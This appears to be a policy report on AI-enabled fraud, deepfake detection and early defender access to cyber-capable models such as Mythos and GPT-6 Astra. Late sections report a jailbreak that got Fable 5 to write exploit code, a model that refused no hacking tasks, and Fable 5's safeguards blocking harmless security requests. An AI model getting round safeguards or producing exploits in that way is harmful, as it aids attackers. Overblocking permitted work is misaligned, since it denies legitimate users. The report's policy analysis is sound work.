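The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) gives the best official figures on the harm from AI-enabled fraud. People reported losing $20.9 billion to internet crime in 2025, and complaints that mentioned AI accounted for $893 million of it, or about 4%. Most of that, $632 million, came from investment scams. AI was reported in only $30 million of the $3.05 billion lost to business email compromise, in which criminals pose as a boss or supplier to redirect a payment. Losses to "distress" calls, which may use a clone of a relative's voice, came to just over $5 million.

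The AI share is probably too low, because the victim of a well-written email can't tell what wrote it. However, some of the gangs that used AI would have succeeded without it. The FBI also began recording AI's involvement only in 2025, so its figures can't yet show a trend. The Consumer Federation of America's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) estimates the true total for 2025 at $148.2 billion and AI-enabled fraud at $6.3 billion. Both are about seven times the FBI's figures, so the estimate allows for unreported crime but adds no evidence about AI's share.

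The number of complaints is a poor guide to the harm. Phishing and similar tricks drew the most complaints in 2025, about 192,000, but the average reported loss was about $1,100. Investment scams drew 73,000 complaints, with an average loss of $118,500. Phishing complaints also fell by more than a third between 2023 and 2025, while total losses across all complaints rose from $12.5 billion to $20.9 billion. AI could therefore do much more damage by keeping up long, friendly conversations with people who have savings than by doubling the number of fraudulent emails.

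### Recognising fakes

People can still recognise many fake voices when they know they may hear one. In *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, Müller and Choong (2026) had 1,768 people judge recordings in an online game. Players identified 71.2% of the fakes, almost as many as in a similar game in 2021. But they accepted only 64.1% of the real voices as real, down from 72.7%, so they had mainly become more suspicious. That suspicion is harmful if it leads people to hang up on their bank's real fraud team.

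The game also overstates how well people spot fakes in practice, since half the clips were fake and the players knew to look for them. Someone who hears their daughter crying on the phone isn't thinking about voice software. Bengio and colleagues cite another study in which listeners mistook AI voice clones for the real speaker 80% of the time.

Fake videos are harder to recognise. People who watched clips by Shykula and colleagues without sound recognised 52.6% of the fakes, compared with about 70 to 75% in two older collections.

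Detection software learns the traces that particular generators leave, so a new generator can defeat it. Researchers often score a detector by how likely it is to rate a random fake as more suspicious than a random genuine clip, so 50% is no better than guessing. One detector that scored 94.3% on an older collection scored 49.8% on the clips by Shykula and colleagues. An image detector in *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (2026) averaged 96.1% across 33 generators it had never seen, but only 53.6% on one of them. A fraudster can choose that generator, so the average can overstate how much protection the detector gives.

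Fakes are even harder to detect once shared on social media, because platforms compress videos and compression removes many of the traces detectors look for. *Reality Perception Gap* (Liu, Luan and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 detectors on videos compressed as platforms do. With false alarms limited to 1% of genuine videos, no detector caught more than 15% of the fakes. On a platform that receives a million genuine videos and 10,000 fakes a day, the best detector would flag at most 1,500 fakes, along with 10,000 genuine videos. *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026) reports similarly poor results for fake crisis footage.

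Detectors sometimes catch up with new generators. *ExposeAnyone* (2026) describes a detector that scored 94.4% on videos from Sora 2, OpenAI's video generator, where earlier detectors had failed. It also performed well on compressed video. It is unclear whether it will do as well on the next generator.

Results for email are mixed. The university's commercial spam filter flagged only one of the 3,949 emails that Czybik and colleagues tested. Heiding and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet sort 381 emails, and it classified 97.25% correctly with no false alarms. But according to an earlier version of the study, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), only 18 of the 381 were legitimate. With so few, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 15%, and no company could accept losing that much real mail. The earlier version also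 concluded that language models increase attackers' incentives far more than they help defenders.

### Checking instead of recognising

Verification makes it unnecessary to recognise a fake. A clerk who gets an urgent call from the finance director can hang up, find the director's number in the company directory and call back. The number has to come from the directory because a fraudster's email may include a false one. A better voice clone doesn't help the fraudster get past this check.

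Requiring staff to call suppliers back to confirm changes to their bank details costs little. If a company handles 50 changes a month and each check takes ten minutes of a clerk's time at $30 an hour, the checks cost $3,000 a year. The average business email compromise reported to the FBI cost about $123,000, so the rule pays for itself if it prevents one every 41 years. A company that follows the rule every time may stop attackers even if they have a large lead in producing convincing messages.

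Delaying large payments gives victims time to notice their mistake. In 2025 the FBI tried to stop $1.16 billion in fraudulent payments after victims had reported them, and banks froze 58% of the money. In one case, a city government in Oregon had sent more than $6 million to a fraudster. The receiving bank recognised the account from an earlier complaint and asked the sending bank to check the payment instructions. They turned out to be false, and the sending bank recalled the money without anyone having to work out whether AI had written the email.

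Neither rule does much to prevent investment scams, which account for the largest AI-related losses. The victim wants to make the payment and will confirm it when the bank calls. About three-quarters of AI-related losses also involved cryptocurrency, which a bank can't freeze once the money has left the bank. These victims need somebody to tell them they are being scammed. The FBI contacted 3,780 victims of cryptocurrency scams in 2025, 78% of whom had not realised this, and estimates that it saved them $226 million, or about $60,000 each.

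Recordings need a different kind of check. A camera can add a digital signature to a video, which shows which device made it and whether anyone has altered the file since. A watermark instead marks content as AI-generated. Bengio and colleagues note that skilled people can remove watermarks, especially when they run an open-weight model. A signature is more useful because the honest party has a reason to keep it. But as long as most genuine videos have no signature, a missing one is little evidence that a video is fake. A signature also can't show whether the scene was staged.

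| Defence | Who must adopt it | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Detection software | Platforms and email providers | The same companies, again with each new generator |
| Calling back | Each organisation | The organisation, in staff time |
| Delaying large payments | Banks | Honest customers, who have to wait |
| Signing genuine media | Camera makers, editing software and platforms | Mostly those companies, though viewers benefit |

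Detection is the easiest defence to deploy widely, since one email provider can scan billions of messages, but it becomes less effective over time. Calling back to verify a request remains effective, though each organisation has to adopt it separately. Payment delays and signatures need cooperation from companies that gain little from them, so they may depend on regulation, such as a rule requiring banks to refund victims.

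### Where one company controls the entrance

Defence is easier when all content has to pass through one company. The streaming service Deezer labels AI-generated tracks and leaves them out of its recommendations. It receives each track directly, before anyone has compressed and reposted it, and it decides what to recommend. Its mistakes are also fairly harmless, because a musician can complain and get a wrong label removed, whereas a mistake about wartime footage could do much more damage.

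A bank has similar control over money. One of the banks in Anthropic's Project Glasswing used Mythos Preview to help detect and stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after an attacker broke into a customer's email account and made fake phone calls. Anthropic doesn't explain what the model noticed or whether the bank's usual checks would have caught the transfer, and a single success reported by the model's developer can't show how often it works. But the case suggests that payment checks are a good place to use a capable model. A bank can compare a payment with the customer's history, the receiving account and the recent calls, and none of these comparisons depends on how realistic the caller's voice was. It can also hold the money while a person checks.

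### Influence campaigns

The effects of influence campaigns are harder to measure than fraud losses, because a fraud victim can check a bank statement but there is no record of how many votes a fake news story changed. People also disagree about which campaigns count as attacks, since honest campaigners also try to change minds.

AI is persuasive in experiments. Bengio and colleagues describe a study of 8,221 people in which AI-written propaganda shifted opinions by 21 percentage points, compared with 23 for real covert propaganda written by people. In another study, with nearly 77,000 participants, conversations with AI about policy shifted views by 12 points. But participants in such studies have agreed to read or talk, unlike voters scrolling through their phones.

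Evidence from outside the laboratory is much weaker. When AI companies investigated influence campaigns that had used their models, they found little sign that people had shared the content widely. Only around 1% of the content that social media users see flagged as misleading is also classified as AI-generated, though this figure misses fakes that nobody recognised. Two likely reasons are that people also hear opposing messages and that getting their attention costs more than writing the message. If writing takes up a tenth of a campaign's budget, making it free saves only that tenth.

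This is a reason to spend defensive money on fraud first, where the losses are known and some of the remedies clearly work. Influence campaigns may still succeed, because a small shift could decide a close election without anyone being able to measure it. Labels probably won't help much against them, since Bengio and colleagues report that telling people AI wrote something hasn't made it less persuasive. The growing distrust that Müller and Choong found may be the more serious problem. A politician can dismiss a genuine recording as fake, though a signature from the camera would make that harder.

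### When restricting a model helps

It is too late to prevent AI-written phishing emails by restricting access to models. Czybik and colleagues generated such emails with small open-weight models on a single graphics chip, so a gang could do the same even if every AI company refused to help. Videos from free models already evade most detectors. In Müller and Choong's game, the fake voices that players found hardest to recognise came from commercial services, but those from the type of system that dominates open-source software were almost as hard.

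Restrictions may still matter where a fraudster needs a model to do more than write. Investment scammers use AI to hold thousands of different conversations, and a stronger model could probably keep a victim's trust for longer. A company that runs the model on its own computers can detect and close an account that is trying to win the trust of a thousand people at once. Keeping the largest models from the public would do less to limit political persuasion. One study that Bengio and colleagues cite found that training a model with ten times the computing power makes it only about 1.8 percentage points more persuasive.

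The case for restriction is strongest for sexual images of real people, which humiliate the victim even when everyone knows they are fake. In a survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries, 2.2% said that someone had made intimate images of them without their consent. Neither detection nor verification prevents the humiliation, so the defence has to start with the generator. Bengio and colleagues report that removing sexual content from a model's training data makes such images harder to produce, and that this protection can last after the developer releases the model for anyone to download.

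## The argument for giving defenders capable models first

Restrictions on a model give only temporary protection, so supporters of early access want selected defenders to use that time to fix the weaknesses that attackers would otherwise exploit. The defenders' window is the time between defenders' first use of a capability and attackers' access to a comparable one.

The argument has five premises:

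1. A few developers reach a dangerous capability before anyone else.
2. Attackers get something comparable only later.
3. Defenders can turn their access into lasting protection in the meantime.
4. The early models don't leak, and the people who receive them don't misuse them.
5. The protection is worth more than the delay costs everyone else.

All five conditions have to hold for the same capability. Defenders gain little from a five-month window if patches take a year to install, or from fast patching if attackers had the capability first.

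### Who gets there first

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) explains how a few companies can stay ahead even though AI gets cheaper to train every year. Training a model to recognise images with 93% accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, because chips did more computation per dollar and better algorithms needed less of it. The paper expresses a model's performance as p = f_a(f_h(i)), where i is the money invested, f_h converts money into computation, and f_a converts computation into performance.

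As hardware and algorithms improve, a given level of performance gets cheaper, so more developers can reach it, and a given budget buys better performance. In the data that Pilz and colleagues cite, computation per dollar doubled about every two years, and the computation needed for image recognition halved about every nine months. At those rates, the cost of a given level of performance falls by a factor of about 3.6 a year. A capability that costs $100 million to train today would cost about $8 million in two years, but a company that still spent $100 million would then get performance that costs $1.3 billion today. The leading developers would therefore still discover new capabilities before others reached them.

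This reasoning doesn't apply where performance has a ceiling. Software has read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so nobody can be far ahead at it. It also doesn't apply where a dangerous ability needs little money. Researchers used ordinary open-weight design tools to get altered protein designs past DNA screening, so no large AI company had a lead in that ability to share with defenders.

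### How long attackers have to wait

The best measurements of the window compare open-weight models, which attackers can use without restrictions, with the best closed ones. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, found that two Chinese open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June, matched February's Claude Opus 4.6 on short tasks, but on simulated networks it got only as far as Opus 4.5, released the previous November.

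Another test, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 real flaws in Chrome's V8 component, along with their patches, and scores how far it gets in building exploits. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reports scores of 57.2% for Claude Mythos Preview, 40.7% for GPT-5.5 and 21.4% for GLM-5.2. The models didn't have to find the flaws, so the test covers only part of an attack. CAISI switched off some of the American models' safeguards, so the public versions would be less useful to an attacker than their scores suggest.

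In July, UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Shen's *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026) reports that it scored 32%, while the top American models averaged 76.2%. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) adds that Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious result, running code of its choice on the target, while the best models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

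The next version, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was much better. Moonshot published its weights in November, and AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that it matched Mythos 5, a closed model from June, on three new simulated networks. On one of them, Kimi completed the attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two, according to *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026). Each successful attack cost about $42, and Kimi refused none of the tasks. Neither model could break into Zero Energy, the network that the newest OpenAI models had beaten, and none of the networks had active defenders.

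Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives a slightly longer estimate, based on an index from the research group Epoch AI.

| Estimate | Open-weight model | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, most of 2025 | Several | 6 to 10 |
| AISI, July 2026, short tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 |
| AISI, July 2026, simulated networks | GLM-5.2 | Almost 7 |
| Barry, November 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 |
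| AISI, December 2026, simulated networks | Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 5, counting to the release of the weights |

The gap therefore seems to have stayed at roughly four to seven months during 2026, although both sides became much more capable. The gap may be shorter for other abilities. Epoch AI estimated the gap in general ability at about four months in early 2026.

Mythos Preview's first users had it by March, and Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out in November, so the window by this measure was probably about eight months. But a rival American company caught up on some tests much sooner. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 passed 71.4% of AISI's expert-level tasks, compared with 68.6% for Mythos Preview. AISI had seen what both models could do by April. The public could use GPT-5.5 with safeguards, so a skilled attacker able to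 get round them may have had to wait only weeks.

Future windows could be shorter or longer. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. Developers can extract capabilities by training a new model on an existing one's answers. The Decoder suggests this reliance on extraction may explain why Chinese models lag in building exploits, since American models block many of the answers a copier would need. If so, safeguards lengthen the window even when they don't stop every attacker. Britain's NCSC expects the abilities of today's best closed models to reach open-weight models in 2027.

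In fraud, there is hardly any time left in which defenders could have a capability that attackers lack. Small open-weight models already write convincing phishing emails, so giving banks a better email writer before anyone else would not protect anyone.

### What small models can already find

Days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the security firm AISLE argued that small models could do much of the same work. Fort's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* describes how AISLE isolated the relevant code for flaws that Anthropic had announced and gave it to eight small, cheap models, most of them open-weight. All eight found a 17-year-old flaw in the operating system FreeBSD. The smallest used only 3.6 billion parameters at a time and cost 11 cents per million tokens (pieces of text). Only one of the eight fully explained a subtler, 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD.

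AISLE also tested whether six of the models could tell that a flaw had been fixed. Each model checked the original FreeBSD code three times and the patched code three times. The models found the flaw in all 18 tests of the original code, but they also wrongly reported a flaw in 12 of the 18 tests of the patched code, and only one model made no mistakes.

These false alarms matter much more when nobody knows where the flaws are. Suppose a program has 10,000 pieces of code, ten of which contain a flaw. A model that catches all ten but wrongly flags 5% of the others produces about 500 false alarms, so only one report in 51 is real. The patched FreeBSD code looked a lot like the flawed version, so a model might raise fewer false alarms on ordinary code, but somebody would still have to check the reports.

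AISLE's test shows that spotting a flaw in the right few lines of code no longer takes a frontier model. Fort acknowledges that this doesn't mean a small model could search a whole operating system unaided. *Are Mythos’ Cyber Capabilities Overstated?* cites the code-scanning company Semgrep's point that AISLE's task was significantly easier than the one Anthropic gave Mythos Preview. The models in AISLE's test also failed to reproduce the most inventive part of Mythos Preview's FreeBSD exploit, although some suggested alternatives that AISLE didn't try.

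AISLE runs its own system for finding flaws with various models, so it benefits if customers believe the system matters more than the model. But its result still weakens the claim that attackers have to wait. Once a patch reveals where a flaw is, a small model could help attackers understand it, so restricting the best model mainly protects against attacks on flaws that nobody has found yet. The result is also encouraging for defenders without early access, because a company that knows its own code well can start searching it with cheap models now.

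### Turning access into lasting protection

Early access protects people only if defenders can find a flaw, write a patch and get it installed before their head start ends. The times below are invented to illustrate how much the result depends on the product.

| Days needed | Web browser | Hospital records program | Old factory controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find and confirm the flaw | 30 | 30 | 30 |
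| Write and test the patch | 10 | 60 | No maker to write it |
| Install it on most machines | 7 | 120 | – |
| Total | 47 | 210 | Never |

With a 150-day window, the browser is safe with more than three months to spare. The hospitals are 60 days too late, so they would need either a 210-day window or a way to install patches in 60 days instead of 120. Faster installation is usually better, because it also helps with every later flaw and doesn't keep the model from anyone.

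The premise fails for the factory controller, and for much of the equipment that runs power grids and water systems. One reason, according to *Superintelligence Strategy*, is that some of these systems must keep old software to work with other equipment. With early access, a factory's owner could still learn that the controller is dangerous and should come off the network, but if attackers get hold of a list of flaws, it helps them more when nobody can patch those flaws. The premise also fails for vaccines, which take longer than any window measured so far.

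Defenders need access to each new model because new code and stronger models will expose more flaws, even in the browser. This may be possible if Pilz and colleagues are right that the leading developers will keep reaching new capabilities first.

### Leaks and misuse

Giving more organisations early access protects more people, but it also increases the number of organisations that attackers could break into. If each has a 1% chance of letting an attacker use the model during the early-access period, the chance that at least one does is about 11% with 12 organisations and 87% with 200.

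If defenders use the model on the developer's computers, a thief with a stolen password gets only temporary access, because the developer can notice strange requests and close the account. If a thief steals the model's weights, the defenders lose their head start permanently. It therefore makes sense to keep the weights with the developer, even if some defenders would rather not send the developer their code.

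Some state agencies both defend and attack computer systems, so the assumption that early access goes only to defenders fails for them. The US National Security Agency protects American systems and also breaks into foreign ones, so giving it a model early equips an attacker as well as a defender. The assumption is much safer for a browser maker, whose staff have little to gain from attacking their own customers.

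### The cost of making others wait

Most defenders don't get early access to capable models. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026), a study of Anthropic's Project Glasswing, notes that about 7,200 outside people and teams received credit for finding at least one vulnerability in 2024. Such researchers had to work without Mythos Preview, as did Chinese companies such as Huawei and Lenovo. People all over the world use these companies' products, and flaws in them are as dangerous to users as flaws in American ones.

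Giving defenders a model first is worthwhile if the expected savings from prevented damage exceed the cost of making everyone else wait. Suppose a five-month delay costs everyone else $20 million a month in unfixed flaws and other lost work, or $100 million in total. If the head start would prevent $300 million of damage, but only when patches arrive in time, the delay is worthwhile if the chance of that is more than one in three. The chance is probably high enough for a browser maker but might not be for hospitals.

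In biological research, the delay can easily do more harm than good. A few months' head start does little for vaccines, but keeping a protein-design model from university laboratories for that long holds up research on ordinary diseases. Withholding the most dangerous abilities from the public may still be justified as a way to prevent attacks directly, but then there would be no particular reason to end the restriction after a few months.

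### Promoting, managing or denying access

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, proposed a scheme in 2025 for deciding who gets a model with strong cyber abilities. It offers developers three approaches:

- To promote access, a developer makes the model widely available and encourages defenders to use it, perhaps with discounts. This suits lower-risk abilities, including those that open-weight models already have.
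- To manage access, a developer gives trusted users more than the public. A software maker might get the full model, and a small security firm a version that shows a flaw is real but won't plan an attack. Everyone else gets the model with its safeguards.
- To deny access by default, a developer lets only a few carefully checked defenders use the model. IAPS reserves this for extreme abilities, such as giving a criminal gang the skills of a state.

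The choice depends largely on how skilled the model is, on a scale from no ability to the ability of a well-funded state. IAPS uses the model's highest score, so a model that scores 2 in one area and 5 in another counts as a 5. IAPS admits that skill is only a rough proxy for risk. A model that is very good at detecting intruders but poor at everything else could score 5, even though releasing it widely would help defenders far more than attackers.

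IAPS then sorts defenders by how much other people depend on them and how well they could use and protect the model.

| Group | Others depend on them | Able to use AI safely | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keystone defenders | Heavily | Yes | Makers of operating systems, large cloud companies |
| Low-maturity critical actors | Heavily | Not without help | Many power and water companies |
| Force multipliers | Less | Yes | Security researchers |

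The first two groups have priority. Companies such as Microsoft would adopt AI anyway, but perhaps not before attackers do. Water companies need much more than access to a model, because they may have nobody who can use it or judge its findings. IAPS suggests, among other options, that a government or developer keep a very capable model to itself and use it to test other organisations' defences. A water company would then get a list of its weaknesses without having to run or secure the model.

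### Who should come first for one component

Suppose two volunteers maintain software that opens compressed files, and ten million devices use it. Seven million get it through one operating system that updates itself. Two million are hospital and office machines whose software comes from 40 companies, and the last million are devices whose makers have gone out of business.

The volunteers should come first, because they can fix the code for everyone. But they may not meet IAPS's minimum standards, which include decent security and a way to monitor how people use the model. A security firm that meets them could run the model and bring the volunteers confirmed flaws with draft patches. The operating system's maker should come next, so that it can test the patch and send it to seven million devices as soon as the details become public. Companies that watch networks for intruders should also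 know in advance, because attackers will study the patch as soon as they see it.

The 40 companies should also get the patch early, along with help if they can't test it quickly. They don't all need the model, and the 5,000 hospitals that use their products don't need it either, because each hospital would find the same flaws and none could change the code. The hospitals need a date for the update and enough staff to install it. Owners of the last million devices can't get a patch, so they need a warning to disconnect or replace the devices.

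Early access to a capable model achieves more when it goes to the people who can repair vulnerable software, even if they are two volunteers maintaining a program that a large hospital uses. Ranking defenders by size or importance alone would put the hospital ahead of the volunteers. The hospital or its security contractor should get access first if the danger is a flaw in how the hospital set up its own network, because they are the ones who can fix it.

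### Other ways to use the time

Some people would rather release models widely from the start, because there are so many defenders. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports this argument from Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, which hosts open models. A hospital can run an open-weight model on its own computers, so its code never leaves the building, and no company can withdraw the model later. Fort also warns against making a vital defence depend on one company's restricted model, and argues that a thousand adequate searchers would find more flaws than one brilliant one. AISI found that a long attack run with the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro cost about $1.19 at list prices, compared with $85 for Claude Opus 4.5, although Opus got further.

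The nonprofit SaferAI replies that attackers adapt faster than hospitals. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) lends this some support, reporting that people on Russian-language hacking forums were discussing how to misuse GLM-5.2 within days of its release. Few hospitals could adopt a new tool that quickly. Wide release is the better policy when attackers already have the capabilities the model offers or when fixes reach users automatically, but a developer that misjudges these conditions can't take back an open-weight model.

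*Superintelligence Strategy* takes nearly the opposite position and argues for withholding catastrophic abilities that favour attackers. States would track advanced AI chips and guard model weights, and AI companies would block dangerous uses. The paper compares relying on defences instead to America's attempt in the 1980s to build a shield against nuclear missiles, which cost a great deal and never overcame the attacker's advantage. The case for withholding is most convincing for biological weapons, where defences take years to develop. In cyber security, an ability that one company withholds may appear in another's open-weight model within months, and defenders who have never seen it will be unprepared. IAPS calls this danger an "offensive overhang".

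The policy researcher Helen Toner proposes treating the delay as an "adaptation buffer", a period in which society prepares for an ability that will eventually spread. Pilz and colleagues describe a similar critical period and suggest that governments use it to learn from leading developers what is coming. Much of the preparation doesn't require the model. Banks can change how they confirm payments, and utilities can take old machines off the internet. But someone has to study the model to know what to prepare for, so a small early-access programme fits this approach.

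Adaptation can reach people whom early access doesn't, such as the owners of devices that will never get a patch. But a few months isn't long enough to replace a power station's control system, so the owner would have to start before the dangerous model exists, based on a forecast such as the NCSC's.

Developers of open-weight models can lengthen the buffer by waiting to publish the weights. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that in August Z.ai announced a two-week delay for GLM-5.3 because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. The company planned to spend the time strengthening its safeguards, which users can remove once they have the weights. Defenders could have made better use of the time, but two weeks is only about the average time maintainers took to patch a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview.

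## How early-access programmes have been run

Anthropic and OpenAI both let defenders use their strongest cyber models before the public can, but they choose those defenders differently. Anthropic began with a short list of organisations whose software much of the world depends on. OpenAI accepts applications, including from individuals, and gives people more access as they prove more about themselves. In the terms IAPS proposed, Anthropic started close to denying access by default, while OpenAI started close to managing it. In June 2026 the US government began to influence both companies' choices.

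OpenAI set the precedent with GPT-2, which it released in four sizes between February and November 2019, watching for misuse of the smaller versions before publishing the larger ones. The delay gave society time to prepare, but only a few research partners got early access, so most defenders received each size at the same time as attackers.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Project Glasswing in April 2026. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* names eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and JPMorganChase. Anthropic also admitted more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Participants use the model, Mythos Preview, over the internet through Anthropic or a large cloud company, so a typical partner never holds its weights.

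The model costs $25 for every million tokens it reads and $125 for every million it writes. If scanning a large program means reading 200 million tokens and writing 20 million, one scan costs $7,500. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits. The full amount, shared equally among 200 organisations, would pay for about 66 scans each. Anthropic also gave $4 million in cash to groups that work on open-source security.

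On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the new group brought in more power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware organisations, many of which maintain code that others rely on. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each organisation had to meet security requirements before getting access. Including so many maintainers of shared code is consistent with the case for giving early access to people who can repair it.

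Anthropic wrote in the same announcement that hundreds of thousands of organisations would probably need such abilities, but that general release had to wait for safeguards no developer yet had. A week later it released the model's successor under two names. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that the public got Claude Fable 5, with safeguards against its use for hacking and sensitive biology, while existing Mythos users got Claude Mythos 5, with some of those safeguards removed.

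The two announcements can be reconciled. Anthropic had wanted safeguards that were both strong and precise, but it released Fable 5 with strong safeguards that were deliberately imprecise, blocking many harmless security requests so as to miss fewer dangerous ones. The public therefore got a better general model, but its cyber abilities remained restricted.

Anthropic also began keeping all Fable and Mythos traffic for 30 days, according to CyberScoop. This lets the company search past traffic for patterns of misuse that a filter missed. During that time, a partner's code, and perhaps a list of its unpatched flaws, is stored on computers the partner does not control.

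In August, Anthropic began offering more defenders the benefits of Claude Mythos 5 without direct access to the model. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes security products that run the model in the background and give customers only a result, such as a suggested patch or an alert. Customers can't ask the model for an exploit. Those on Anthropic's Enterprise plans could use Mythos 5 this way immediately through Claude Security, and security companies were to build it into their own products.

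### Trusted Access for Cyber and Daybreak

OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 with automated identity checks. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models* reports that OpenAI then added tiers for people willing to provide more evidence of their work as defenders. Individuals could verify their identity, and companies could apply for a whole team. In April, OpenAI introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, the first of several models that refuse less security work than the public versions.

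Organisations that apply must tell OpenAI who they are and how they plan to use the model, and accept extra contract terms. In May, OpenAI still blocked trusted users' requests to steal passwords, hide from defenders, deploy malicious software or attack other people's systems. From June, individuals using the most permissive models also needed phishing-resistant logins.

In August, OpenAI reorganised access into two tiers (OpenAI, *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows*, 2026). Daybreak Blue gives most defenders the general model (GPT-5.6 Sol at the time) without the outer filters that can block legitimate work. Daybreak Red gives people whose authorised work includes building exploits to test systems a model trained for security (GPT-5.6-Cyber at the time).

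OpenAI measured how often each would carry out advanced requests, such as developing a chain of exploits.

| Model and access | Advanced requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, the earlier security model | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

On these requests Blue hardly differs from public access, because the model still refuses. Nearly all the added danger is therefore in Red, so OpenAI can grant Blue access much more freely. OpenAI controls both tiers through identity checks, monitoring, limits on use and signed declarations. Since September, individuals have also needed a physical security key to log in, which makes accounts hard to steal but is no evidence of the owner's intentions.

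OpenAI was more careful with its next general model, GPT-6 Astra. In early August it told the government that it would delay the model because it couldn't rule out critical cyber abilities (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed on 1 September that the model had reached that level, the first to do so. OpenAI defines a critical model as one that, with the right tools, can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

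Two days later OpenAI gave Astra to selected Daybreak organisations and promised it to paying customers "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). A few days is too short to repair much. The longer restriction applied to the strongest cyber features, which Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) says OpenAI kept for a small group of testers. In November approved defenders got GPT-6 Cyber. (OpenAI runs a separate programme for biology, Rosalind Biodefense.)

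### The US government steps in

On 2 June, the day Glasswing expanded, President Trump signed an executive order on frontier models. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) describes a voluntary framework for giving the government and "trusted partners" secure early access. The order rules out using the framework to create a mandatory licence. According to the law firm McDermott's summary, *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*, the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's cyber defence agency had 60 days to develop a classified test of cyber ability, and models above a certain threshold would count as "covered".

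According to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, the developer of a covered model can give the government up to 30 days of access before any trusted partner gets the model, and the developer and the government then choose the partners together. The public may wait much longer than 30 days, because public release usually comes after the partners' access, according to Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*.

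The review can also shorten the time defenders have before attackers catch up. If attackers will have a comparable model 150 days after a developer finishes its own, a 30-day review leaves partners 120 days. This would matter little to the browser maker in the earlier example, but the hospitals' patches would be 90 days late instead of 60. The review is still worthwhile if it catches a serious weakness in the safeguards.

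On the evening of 12 June, ten days after the order, the government went beyond asking and directed Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality immediately, so it switched both models off for everyone.

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the government's letter gave no specific reason. The company understood that the government had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards. It argued that recalling a widely used model over one narrow jailbreak would stop nearly all new releases if the same standard were applied to everyone.

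Researchers at Amazon, a Glasswing partner, found the jailbreak. They got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws and could write the same code. If so, the jailbreak did not help attackers do more than they already could with a model they could download. That is a strong argument against the recall, although Anthropic was judging its own product and the government may have feared that a small gap in the safeguards was a sign of larger ones.

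Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the technique more than 99% of the time but also blocked harmless coding requests more often. On 26 June the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners" (Fortune, 2026), all of them American organisations. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available again the next day. Foreign Glasswing partners had to wait while Anthropic negotiated further.

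Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026) reports that OpenAI had meanwhile given vetted companies and researchers a more permissive GPT-5.5-Cyber. Defenders with access to both companies' models were therefore better protected against the shutdown than those who relied on one.

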